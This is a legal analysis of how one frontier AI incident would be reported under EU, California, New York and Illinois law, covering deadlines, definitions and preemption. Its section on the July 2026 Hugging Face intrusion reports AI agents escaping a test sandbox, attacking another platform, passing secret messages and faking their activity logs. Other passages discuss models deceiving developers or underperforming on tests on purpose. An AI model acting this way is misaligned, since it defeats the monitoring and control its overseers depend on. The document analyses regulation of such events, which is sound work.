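# Reporting one AI incident under EU, California and New York law: deadlines, substitute compliance and federal preemption

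## Which laws require AI developers to report, and to whom

Companies that train the most powerful AI models, known as frontier models, have legal duties to report serious accidents involving those models to governments. From 1 January 2027, if a model escapes its developer's control and people get hurt, the developer may have to send separate reports to the European Commission's AI Office, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), an office inside New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) and authorities in Illinois. No general rule lets a report to one of them count for the others. New York's law, in the amended text published by the New York State Senate, makes its duties "cumulative" with those under any other law, so a developer that has already reported to the AI Office or Cal OES must still report to the New York office. That office may forward the report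 to other government bodies, but the statute does not treat the forwarded copy as the developer's own report to them.

Governments want these reports because the companies hold much of the relevant expertise and evidence. California trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies then check the claims, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put the state's law into practice (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). California's law inspired the ones in New York and Illinois, and all three use the term "critical safety incident" for the event that a developer must report. The EU rules use "serious incident", and the two definitions only partly overlap.

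### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It puts extra duties on providers of such models "with systemic risk", roughly models capable enough to do large-scale harm. These providers must assess and reduce the risks, secure the model, and track and report serious incidents. According to METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, these duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

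The Act leaves much of the detail to the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document whose safety and security chapter describes how a provider can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed that chapter, and Meta has declined. The Act still applies to companies that do not sign. Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised European standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

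The Act requires every covered provider to report incidents, but the deadlines counted in days come from the Code. A signatory can show that it met those deadlines. Meta, which did not sign the Code, must also report, but it has to persuade the Commission that its own procedure is good enough, with less certainty about what the Commission will accept.

### The three state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires AI developers to report incidents to Cal OES, the state's emergency-management office.

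New York took longer to settle its version, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature passed a first bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, but only after lawmakers had agreed to change it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, lawmakers introduced the agreed amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The amendment replaced the original article with a text that closely follows California's.

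Readers who look up the RAISE Act should check the date of what they find, because some commentary describes the Act before it was amended. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes a law for developers who had spent more than $100 million on computing, with a separate $5 million test for smaller models distilled from large ones. The amendment removed both tests. Commentators disagree about how closely the amended Act matches California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* treats the safety frameworks that the two states require as identical, whereas METR considers New York's more detailed. Commentators don't dispute that New York requires incidents to be reported sooner than California does.

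Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its coverage matches California's. Its most distinctive requirement is a yearly independent audit of whether a large developer has followed the required procedures. The incident-reporting duty starts on 1 January 2027, and the audit and published safety framework are required from 1 January 2028.

The table compares only the incident reporting requirements of the four laws. For the state laws, METR gives no enforcement date separate from the date each duty takes effect.

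| Law | Who is covered | Authority that receives reports | Duty applies from | Enforcement can begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that have used, or expect to use, more than 10^25 operations to train a model for deployment in the EU; the AI Office can make exceptions in both directions | AI Office of the European Commission | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Cal OES | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
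| New York RAISE Act | As in California, where the model has a link to New York | DIGIT, an office within DFS | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, New York and Illinois also require the developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction. California has a faster rule for such cases, too. In New York, the alert does not replace the report to the state office, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

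### Compute and revenue thresholds

All four laws use the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model as a stand-in for how capable, and so how dangerous, it might be. The EU threshold is 10^25 operations, and the state threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations therefore falls under the EU Act but none of the state laws.

The EU threshold is also more flexible, because the AI Office can exempt a model above it or apply the rules to a model below it. New York's definition does not allow this discretion.

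New York's definitions, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, count the computing power used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes along with the original training run. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has therefore used 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold. A company can also come under the Act before its model is finished, because the definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training" and intends to use enough computing power to exceed the threshold.

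It is less clear whether the Act covers a company that fine-tunes a frontier model someone else built. The computing power counted for a model includes the original training run, so the modified model may well be a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing power, and a company that only does a little fine-tuning has used far less. On the most natural reading, the Act does not cover such a company. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* is more cautious. It says that buying or using someone else's AI does not by itself make a business a frontier developer, but that fine-tuning and material modification call for a closer look.

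Revenue matters only under the state laws, and only at the second step. A frontier developer becomes a *large* frontier developer if its gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, so one whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 counts as large from the start of 2027. New York's definition includes affiliates, so if a small laboratory belongs to a big corporate group, the group's revenue counts toward the laboratory's total.

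The biggest developers meet every one of these tests and will be subject to all four regimes from January. A model above 10^26 operations also exceeds the 10^25 threshold, and companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell their models in Europe and across the United States and earn far more than $500 million a year.

### Duties for every frontier developer and for large ones

The duty to report a critical safety incident does not depend on revenue. New York's codified text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), applies the duty to "a frontier developer" without mentioning size, and METR describes California's duty in the same terms. Press coverage has obscured this point. The Paypers, for example, presented the RAISE Act as a law for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations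 would still have to report such an incident.

Every frontier developer in New York must also publish a basic transparency report, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions, when it releases a new or substantially modified model. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, which the state laws define broadly as a risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in property damage.

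Large developers carry a good deal more:

- They must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.
- Their transparency reports must summarise those risk assessments and the part that outside evaluators played in them.
- Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models.
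- In New York and Illinois they must keep a disclosure statement on file and pay a share of what it costs the state to run the scheme.

California also has the first three of these duties. The quarterly summaries go to the same office as incident reports, but they are due whether or not anything has gone wrong, and filing one does not satisfy the duty to report an incident.

The civil penalties in the California and New York laws apply only to large frontier developers. New York's Attorney General can sue them for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Smaller developers must also report, but neither law sets a fine for them if they fail to. They may still face other legal action in New York, because the Act leaves remedies under existing law untouched. Even so, the lack of a dedicated fine weakens the incentive to report for the companies likely to have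 the smallest safety teams.

### New York's territorial limit and the RAISE Portal

The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York State. Under the section's wording, coverage depends on the model's connection to New York rather than on the company's headquarters or the place where harm occurs. If a California company offers a model to New York customers and the model causes injuries in Texas, the company would still owe New York a report. A model that the company uses only in its California laboratories, with no staff, servers or users in New York, would seem to fall outside the Act. The Act also exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities, along with Empire AI, the state's research-computing consortium.

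The Act requires reports to go to an "office" within DFS, which the law firm Davis Polk described as unnamed in its summary of the legislation. Hochul gave the role to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which she had announced in her 2026 State of the State address. She plans to use it for more than the RAISE Act. *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*, a statement from her administration carried by EIN Presswire, describes a central body for digital safety whose first task is to regulate large frontier developers. The office's first full-time employee was Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported his appointment only weeks before registration opened.

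On 10 November 2026 New York opened the RAISE Portal, a website where large developers must register with DIGIT by 1 January 2027. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires the disclosure statement to give the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts to answer the state's questions. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement.

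A smaller frontier developer has to report incidents even though it does not have to register. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents to DIGIT, so the office may learn of an incident before the developer reports it. If a large developer fails to report, the case goes to the Attorney General, Letitia James, who announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

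### Preemption

Federal law could override the state reporting duties, which lawyers call preemption. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so a state rule gives way if it conflicts with federal law or if Congress has chosen to displace it.

The state laws have faced possible federal preemption for a year. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) observed that New York and California were setting the country's rules by default while Congress struggled to agree on any. Federal preemption could remove the duties to report to Cal OES, DIGIT and the Illinois authorities, but not the duty to report to the AI Office, which rests on European law. Illinois has itself preempted local rules through SB 315, which reserves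 the regulation of frontier models to the state, so Chicago cannot add its own reporting rule.

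## Deciding which laws an event triggers

A frontier developer subject to all of these laws may owe a report to only one authority, because the laws cover different events. In California and New York, the duty to report usually depends on whether the event killed or injured someone. In the EU, a serious security breach can be enough to require a report, at least for companies that signed the Code of Practice.

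### How the definitions compare

California's definition is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and New York's is in the section of its General Business Law that Public.Law reproduces. Both cover four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alteration or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.
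- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception by a frontier model against its own developer, to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

California and New York define all four categories in the same words, apart from numbering and punctuation. Illinois has the same definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI. Summaries of the laws are less reliable than the texts. For example, Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* adds loss of property to the loss-of-control category, but neither statute includes it there.

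The catastrophic-risk category covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The actual harm probably has to reach that scale, because a risk of mass casualties has hardly materialised until they occur. Arnold and Llerena also read the category this way. A looser reading might cover smaller harm from an event that could have killed 50 people.

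California's whistleblower rules define the same term more broadly. Their definition includes theft of model weights that causes only property damage, and it also applies to foundation models below the frontier threshold. It helps determine which employees the rules protect but does not add to what the company must report to Cal OES.

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* pointed out that the Act does not settle how serious the other harms must be. The Commission has drafted guidance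 on the term, but the law firm Freshfields notes that the draft covers only the separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, not the one for general-purpose models.

The safety chapter of the Code of Practice, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), repeats the harms in the Act and adds "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". A signatory must report an incident even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was responsible.

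| Event | California and New York | AI Act, Article 3(49) | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Only if death or bodily injury results | Only if it leads to one of the harms in the Act | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Cyberattack by a model | Only if it also fits one of the four state categories | Only if it leads to one of the harms in the Act | Yes, if serious |
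| A single death | Only through weight theft or loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Serious harm to mental health | No | Probably; the Act refers only to "health" | Yes |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Only if it also fits one of the four state categories | Yes | Yes |
| Breach of EU fundamental-rights obligations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Serious harm to property | Only above $1 billion, in an incident of a listed kind | Yes | Yes |
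| Deception of the developer, with no harm | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk and the evaluation exclusion does not apply | No | No, unless it leads to a serious breach |

The EU covers a wider set of harms than any current US state law, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes. But California and New York may require an incident report for one event in the table that the EU does not cover, in which a model hides its activity from its developer and the developer discovers this before any damage occurs.

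### Stolen weights and no known injury

Suppose hackers copy a frontier model's weights, and nobody knows of any injury. The developer does not have to file an incident report in California or New York, because the weight-theft category requires death or bodily injury. Both states count intangible property, but the theft falls outside the catastrophic-risk category even if the weights are worth more than $1 billion, because people stole them and the model did none of the things on that category's list.

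The answer could change if the model copied out its own weights. It would have evaded its developer's control, and if it disguised what it was doing, the deception category might apply even without any injury. A developer that discovers a leak therefore has to work out who or what took the weights before it can rule out a duty to report to a state.

A theft that is not reportable at first could become reportable months later if a criminal uses the stolen model in an attack that injures people, because the theft would then arguably have resulted in bodily injury. The state would learn of the theft only after the harm, though an earlier warning might have helped to prevent it.

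The EU Code lists the theft itself as a reportable breach, and signatories must report it within days. The wording leaves some doubt, because it covers breaches that the model's "involvement" led to, and a model doesn't cause an ordinary theft of itself. However, the brackets in "(self-)exfiltration" make sense only if the Code covers theft by outsiders as well as a model that copies itself.

The second, more serious problem is that the Code's glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definition wherever the two might conflict, and that definition, in Article 3(49), does not mention cybersecurity breaches. Read strictly, this could mean that a theft that leads to none of the harms in the Act is not a "serious incident", so the Code's deadline never applies to it. But the Code lists breaches separately from property damage and gives them a shorter deadline, which suggests that its drafters thought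 a breach serious in itself.

A signatory would be wise to report, because reporting should do it little harm, while staying silent would rely on the strict reading being correct. The Commission holds that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, although the firm wonders whether this will hold in practice. Meta, which did not sign the Code, would have to decide the harder question of whether the copying of its weights is "serious harm to property" when it still has the originals.

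### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking ability and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible.

The intrusion caused no physical injury and limited financial loss, according to Arnold and Llerena. That rules out the weight-theft, catastrophic-risk and loss-of-control categories under state law. The agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which resembles the conduct in California's definition of catastrophic risk, but the harm was far too small to meet that definition.

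This leaves deception, which has three requirements. The agents must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring, they must have done so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and the episode must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had deceived anyone. The agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and no public evidence showed that they had tried to hide what they did. METR published an investigation with stronger evidence in late August. The agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Neither state defines "deceptive techniques", but faking logs is hard to describe as anything else. It also seems to fit the Code's glossary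 definition of deception, which is behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including to evade oversight.

The deception category in California's law excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so Arnold and Llerena think that this part of the definition is arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better. The exclusion appears only in the deception category, so being under evaluation would have made no difference if the agents had lost control of a system and injured someone.

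The hardest requirement to meet is a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argued that almost any gain in capability increases the potential for harm, and that a break-in with limited losses falls far short of mass casualties. METR's findings weaken this argument somewhat. About 1,200 agents found the message board they were using, and 700 of them joined the attack, which looks more like a dangerous loss of control than one model taking a shortcut would. Still, a developer would have to infer a risk to more than 50 lives, or of $1 billion in damage, from an event that did not come close to causing either. A reasonable lawyer could have advised OpenAI that the event met this requirement or that it did not.

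California's officials decided that the law did not apply. On 10 August, about two weeks before METR published the evidence about the logs, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Cal OES also defended the law's narrow scope in a statement to Mission Local for an article that described METR's findings.

No public information indicates that OpenAI filed an SB 53 report with Cal OES, or that the office demanded one. A voluntary report might not have become public, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

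On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its tests. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, but none for failing to report under SB 53. So a developer can face a lawsuit over an incident even if it wasn't required to report it.

New York's law was not yet in force. If a similar event happens after 1 January 2027, DIGIT will apply the same four categories, but it can interpret them differently from Cal OES.

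#### What the EU received

European Commission officials told reporters at the end of July that both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, had briefed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials described the contacts as bilateral, expected more information from both companies and left open whether they would "follow up more formally".

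Whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report is still in dispute. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, say it did, but that the Act may not cover future incidents. The Code supports their view of the Hugging Face incident, since it lists cyberattacks and commits signatories to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which would include testing.

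Parts of the Act also support the opposite view. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on models before they go on the market, and at least one of the models involved was unreleased. The harm might not meet the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49). The best argument that it does may concern personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. According to KQED, it was still unclear at the end of July whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

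OpenAI's handling of two other incidents suggests that companies don't know where the threshold lies. In early September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about a German website for developers. Thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used the site as a noticeboard between May and July, making 14,666 edits, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The next day *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) questioned whether the Act had required OpenAI to file. Later that month Euractiv reported that OpenAI had not filed a formal report about another incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company.

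The AI Office has begun using its enforcement powers. It sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, some of them about model safety, security and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission has not named the companies that received the safety requests. By mid-October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Constantin added that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The investigation may produce the first official view on whether an escape during testing counts as a serious incident.

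### A dangerous capability found in testing

Suppose an internal test shows that a model can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon. Nobody has used the model this way, and it has not deceived or attacked anyone. OpenAI faced a comparable situation in August 2026 with its then-unreleased model Astra, which Fortune (2026) described as having hit a critical safety threshold.

A finding like this starts no incident deadline in California, New York or the EU. The definitions all cover events that have happened, such as an injury, a breach or an act of deception, and a capability is only something that could lead to one. The finding may well show a catastrophic risk, which the state laws define as a foreseeable and material risk, but such a risk triggers the reporting duty only when it materialises and causes harm. The states' faster rule for imminent danger also applies only once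 a critical safety incident exists.

The one exception is that the deception category could apply if the model deliberately performs badly on the test to hide what it can do and the developer notices. The exclusion would not obviously cover this case, because a biological-weapons test is not designed to elicit deception of the developer. Hiding such a capability is also fairly good evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

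Other duties do respond to a dangerous capability, but more slowly.

#### The two-week notice under Article 52

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the criterion for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The criterion is "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

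Developers of most frontier models will have notified the Commission long before the test. A company that plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations knows in advance that it will cross the threshold, so it should notify the Commission early. Article 52 does not require a second notice when the company later discovers that the model can help with biological weapons.

The notice matters more for a smaller model. If a company trains one with 6 × 10^24 operations and its tests show that the model performs as well as the best in the world, the presumption does not apply, but the model may still meet the criterion itself. The two weeks would then run from that point. The trigger is still the model's general capability, so a small model that was unusually good at one dangerous task might not qualify.

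#### Model reports under the Code

Signatories of the Code must also give the AI Office a Model Report, which explains why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version first and take up to 15 more business days to submit the full report.

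If the test concerns a model already on the market, the company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the finding has materially undermined the report's justification. A newly discovered ability to help with weapons would often do that. The company must finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" and give the AI Office access within five business days after the update is "confirmed", which the glossary defines as having received the approvals required by the company's own governance procedures. The five days therefore start when the company has approved the update, not when it makes the discovery, so a slow internal sign-off delays the deadline.

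A signatory must provide an updated report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities have not changed. But if the company keeps a model for internal use and never puts it on the market, the finding could trigger neither a Model Report nor a new notice under Article 52.

#### State summaries of internal-use risk

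The quarterly summaries that large developers send to the states are meant to cover this gap. In them, developers report what they have found about catastrophic risk from internal use. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a single portal that accepts both these summaries and incident reports.

On the three-month schedule, a company that makes a discovery on 2 January, just after filing a summary, might not tell the state until the end of March. It might not tell the state at all, because it only has to summarise assessments of risk from *internal use*, and a test of whether customers could misuse the model may not count as one. The results of that test would instead go into the transparency report that a large developer publishes when it releases the model. A smaller frontier developer does not have to send summaries, so an internal discovery there may trigger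 no state duty.

The rule could discourage companies from looking for risks. Arnold and Llerena warn that tying a reporting duty to risk assessments gives companies a reason to skip the assessments or do them less rigorously, unless the law sets minimum requirements for them. California partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer can face a penalty for not following its framework, but it writes the framework itself, so it has considerable control over how rigorous the assessments are.

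The states also differ in what officials can do with the summaries. California restricts access to staff with a specific need to know, and the provision that lets officials forward incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government does not mention the summaries. New York's office can share both incident reports and summaries with other government bodies, as Gluck notes. A warning about biological weapons is most useful to the federal agencies that deal with them, so New York's rule seems better for this purpose.

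### Narrow or wide definitions

The main argument for narrow definitions is that they prevent large numbers of reports that contain little useful information. SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local. The office must review every report a developer files. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "one of 80 known incidents", and if each had required a report, officials could have spent most of their time on minor ones. A large developer also risks a penalty if it fails to file a required report, so a vague, broad trigger would encourage its lawyers to report almost everything. The engineers who would have to help with the reports are often also the ones trying to contain the incident.

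The argument against limiting reports to deaths and billion-dollar losses is that the government would learn little it would not have found out anyway. Arnold and Llerena add that a developer often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or whether an event shows increased risk, until someone has investigated. The present definitions therefore call for findings that officials need the report to investigate. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures, even when nobody is hurt. To limit the burden, they suggest short initial notices, longer deadlines for less urgent events and reports that combine several incidents.

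Laws should use a word like "deception" carefully, because it could describe many small episodes and bring in too many reports. Stolen weights pose less of that risk, because thefts of frontier weights should be rare and a company can usually tell whether one has occurred. California and New York could therefore drop the injury requirement for stolen weights without receiving many more reports. The requirement also suits theft poorly, because the harm may come long afterwards from someone the company has never heard of.

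Under the Code, near misses can oblige a signatory to update its Model Report, but they do not each require an incident report. If a serious incident follows, the signatory must report any related pattern of near misses it has detected. This reduces paperwork, but regulators receive the information later.

Support for a wider rule has grown since July, including from OpenAI. In August the company asked California to make developers monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face intrusion closely fits that description, which does not require an injury. However, the proposal as Engadget quotes it concerns monitoring, which would not by itself oblige developers to report such events. State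 Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

In California, a change to the categories would probably have to come from the legislature. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not to the definition of "critical safety incident". New York gives its regulators power to make rules, according to Gluck, so DFS may be able to clarify what counts as a deceptive technique or a loss of control. DFS probably can't drop the injury requirement, because that is part of the statute.

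## Working out each deadline for a single event

Once a developer knows that an event is reportable, it has to work out the deadline for each report separately, because the laws allow different amounts of time and count from different facts. One report can be due before another even if its reporting period started later.

In this table, "incident" means a critical safety incident in the state rows and a serious incident in the EU rows.

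| Rule | Time allowed | What starts the clock | Who must receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Cal OES |
| New York | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one did | DIGIT |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General |
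| All three states, if people are in danger | 24 hours | Discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Code: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |
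| Code: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above | As above |
| Code: death | 10 days | As above | As above |
| Code: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | As above | As above |

### Discovery in California

California's statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident". The section doesn't define discovery, so the 15 days could run from the day a company learns the facts or from the day it concludes, after legal review, that they amount to a critical safety incident, which might be several days later.

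The wording of the section favours the earlier day. Elsewhere, the section uses "discovers" for a developer that discovers an imminent danger and for one that discovers more information after filing. In both cases, the word seems to mean finding something out. The 24-hour rule would do little good if the 24 hours began only after a committee had finished deliberating. A California State Assembly committee analysis also describes the bill's purpose as tracking and addressing severe events "in a timely manner".

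The argument for the other reading is that a developer must discover a *critical safety incident*, which is a legal category, and parts of its definition take time to assess. This argument is fairly strong for deception by a model, because the developer must judge whether the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It is much weaker when someone steals a model and uses it to injure a person, because the developer needs few facts to recognise the incident. A developer that counts the deadline from the day it learns the facts will be on time under either reading.

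### The 72-hour rules

New York's text, as published by the New York State Senate, allows 72 hours to report, counted from "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or from learning facts sufficient to support a reasonable belief that one has. It doesn't specify which starting point applies if the two fall on different days. DIGIT's official page, as Infobae describes it, repeats both starting points.

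The clock probably starts with whichever fact comes first. A developer could argue that it may choose either one and wait for its own determination, but it could then postpone that determination for as long as it liked, and the second starting fact would have no effect.

Comparing the RAISE Act with an older New York rule supports this reading. The Department of Financial Services, which houses DIGIT, also has a cybersecurity regulation that gives companies 72 hours to report. That period starts when the company "makes a determination", according to *Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard*, an article from the law firm Wiley. Lawmakers would have had little reason to add a second starting fact to the RAISE Act if they had wanted only a determination to start the clock. A compliance team used to the cybersecurity rule could therefore miss the RAISE deadline by finishing its internal classification before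 reporting.

In practice, the clock will nearly always start when a company learns facts that give it reason to believe an incident occurred, because it will rarely determine that one occurred before then. The determination is still useful to an investigator because it tends to leave a dated record, which shows the latest the clock could have started.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* omits the determination trigger, so the 72 hours run only from when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Both Illinois authorities must receive the report within that period. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as "substantially harmonized", but a developer covered by all three has to organise its incident response around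 72 hours, even though California allows 15 days.

None of the three reporting sections settles whose knowledge counts as the developer's. If an engineer sees the crucial evidence on Wednesday and the legal department learns of it on Friday, the company would be unwise to count the deadline from Friday. It should record when each important fact reached its staff, because it may later have to show when the reporting period began.

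### The 24-hour alert

The 24-hour deadline for alerting the police or another suitable authority presumably runs from when the developer discovers the danger, which could be well after it discovers the incident. If a developer reports an injury caused by a stolen model and learns a week later that the thieves are about to attack again, a new 24-hour period begins at that point.

This alert doesn't replace the report to the state office. California and New York make the ordinary reporting duty "subject to" the paragraph about the alert. Those words more naturally mean that a developer can't use the longer period to justify delaying a warning, though a developer could read them to mean that the 24-hour rule replaces the ordinary duty in an emergency. Illinois has the same two duties without the words "subject to".

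The rest of each statute also suggests that a call to the police does not replace the report. The state offices must review developers' reports and publish yearly summaries of them, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If a call replaced the report, the offices could miss the most dangerous incidents and leave them out of their summaries.

One alert may be enough for all three states, since none of them names a particular authority. In California, a developer might even meet both the alert and the reporting duties with one filing. Cal OES is an emergency-management office, so a full report that reached it within 24 hours could arguably serve as the alert too, if Cal OES was a suitable authority for that incident. The developer would still have to consider whether the police could respond faster.

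### The EU's time limits

Article 55 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives signatories of the Code the four periods in the table, which other companies could use as a guide.

The Code's periods are outer limits. Its general commitment on incidents repeats the words "without undue delay", and the Code sets each period as "not later than" a number of days. A signatory that has everything it needs on the first day shouldn't wait until the fifth to report. Missing information doesn't justify waiting either, because the initial report can state what the company doesn't yet know.

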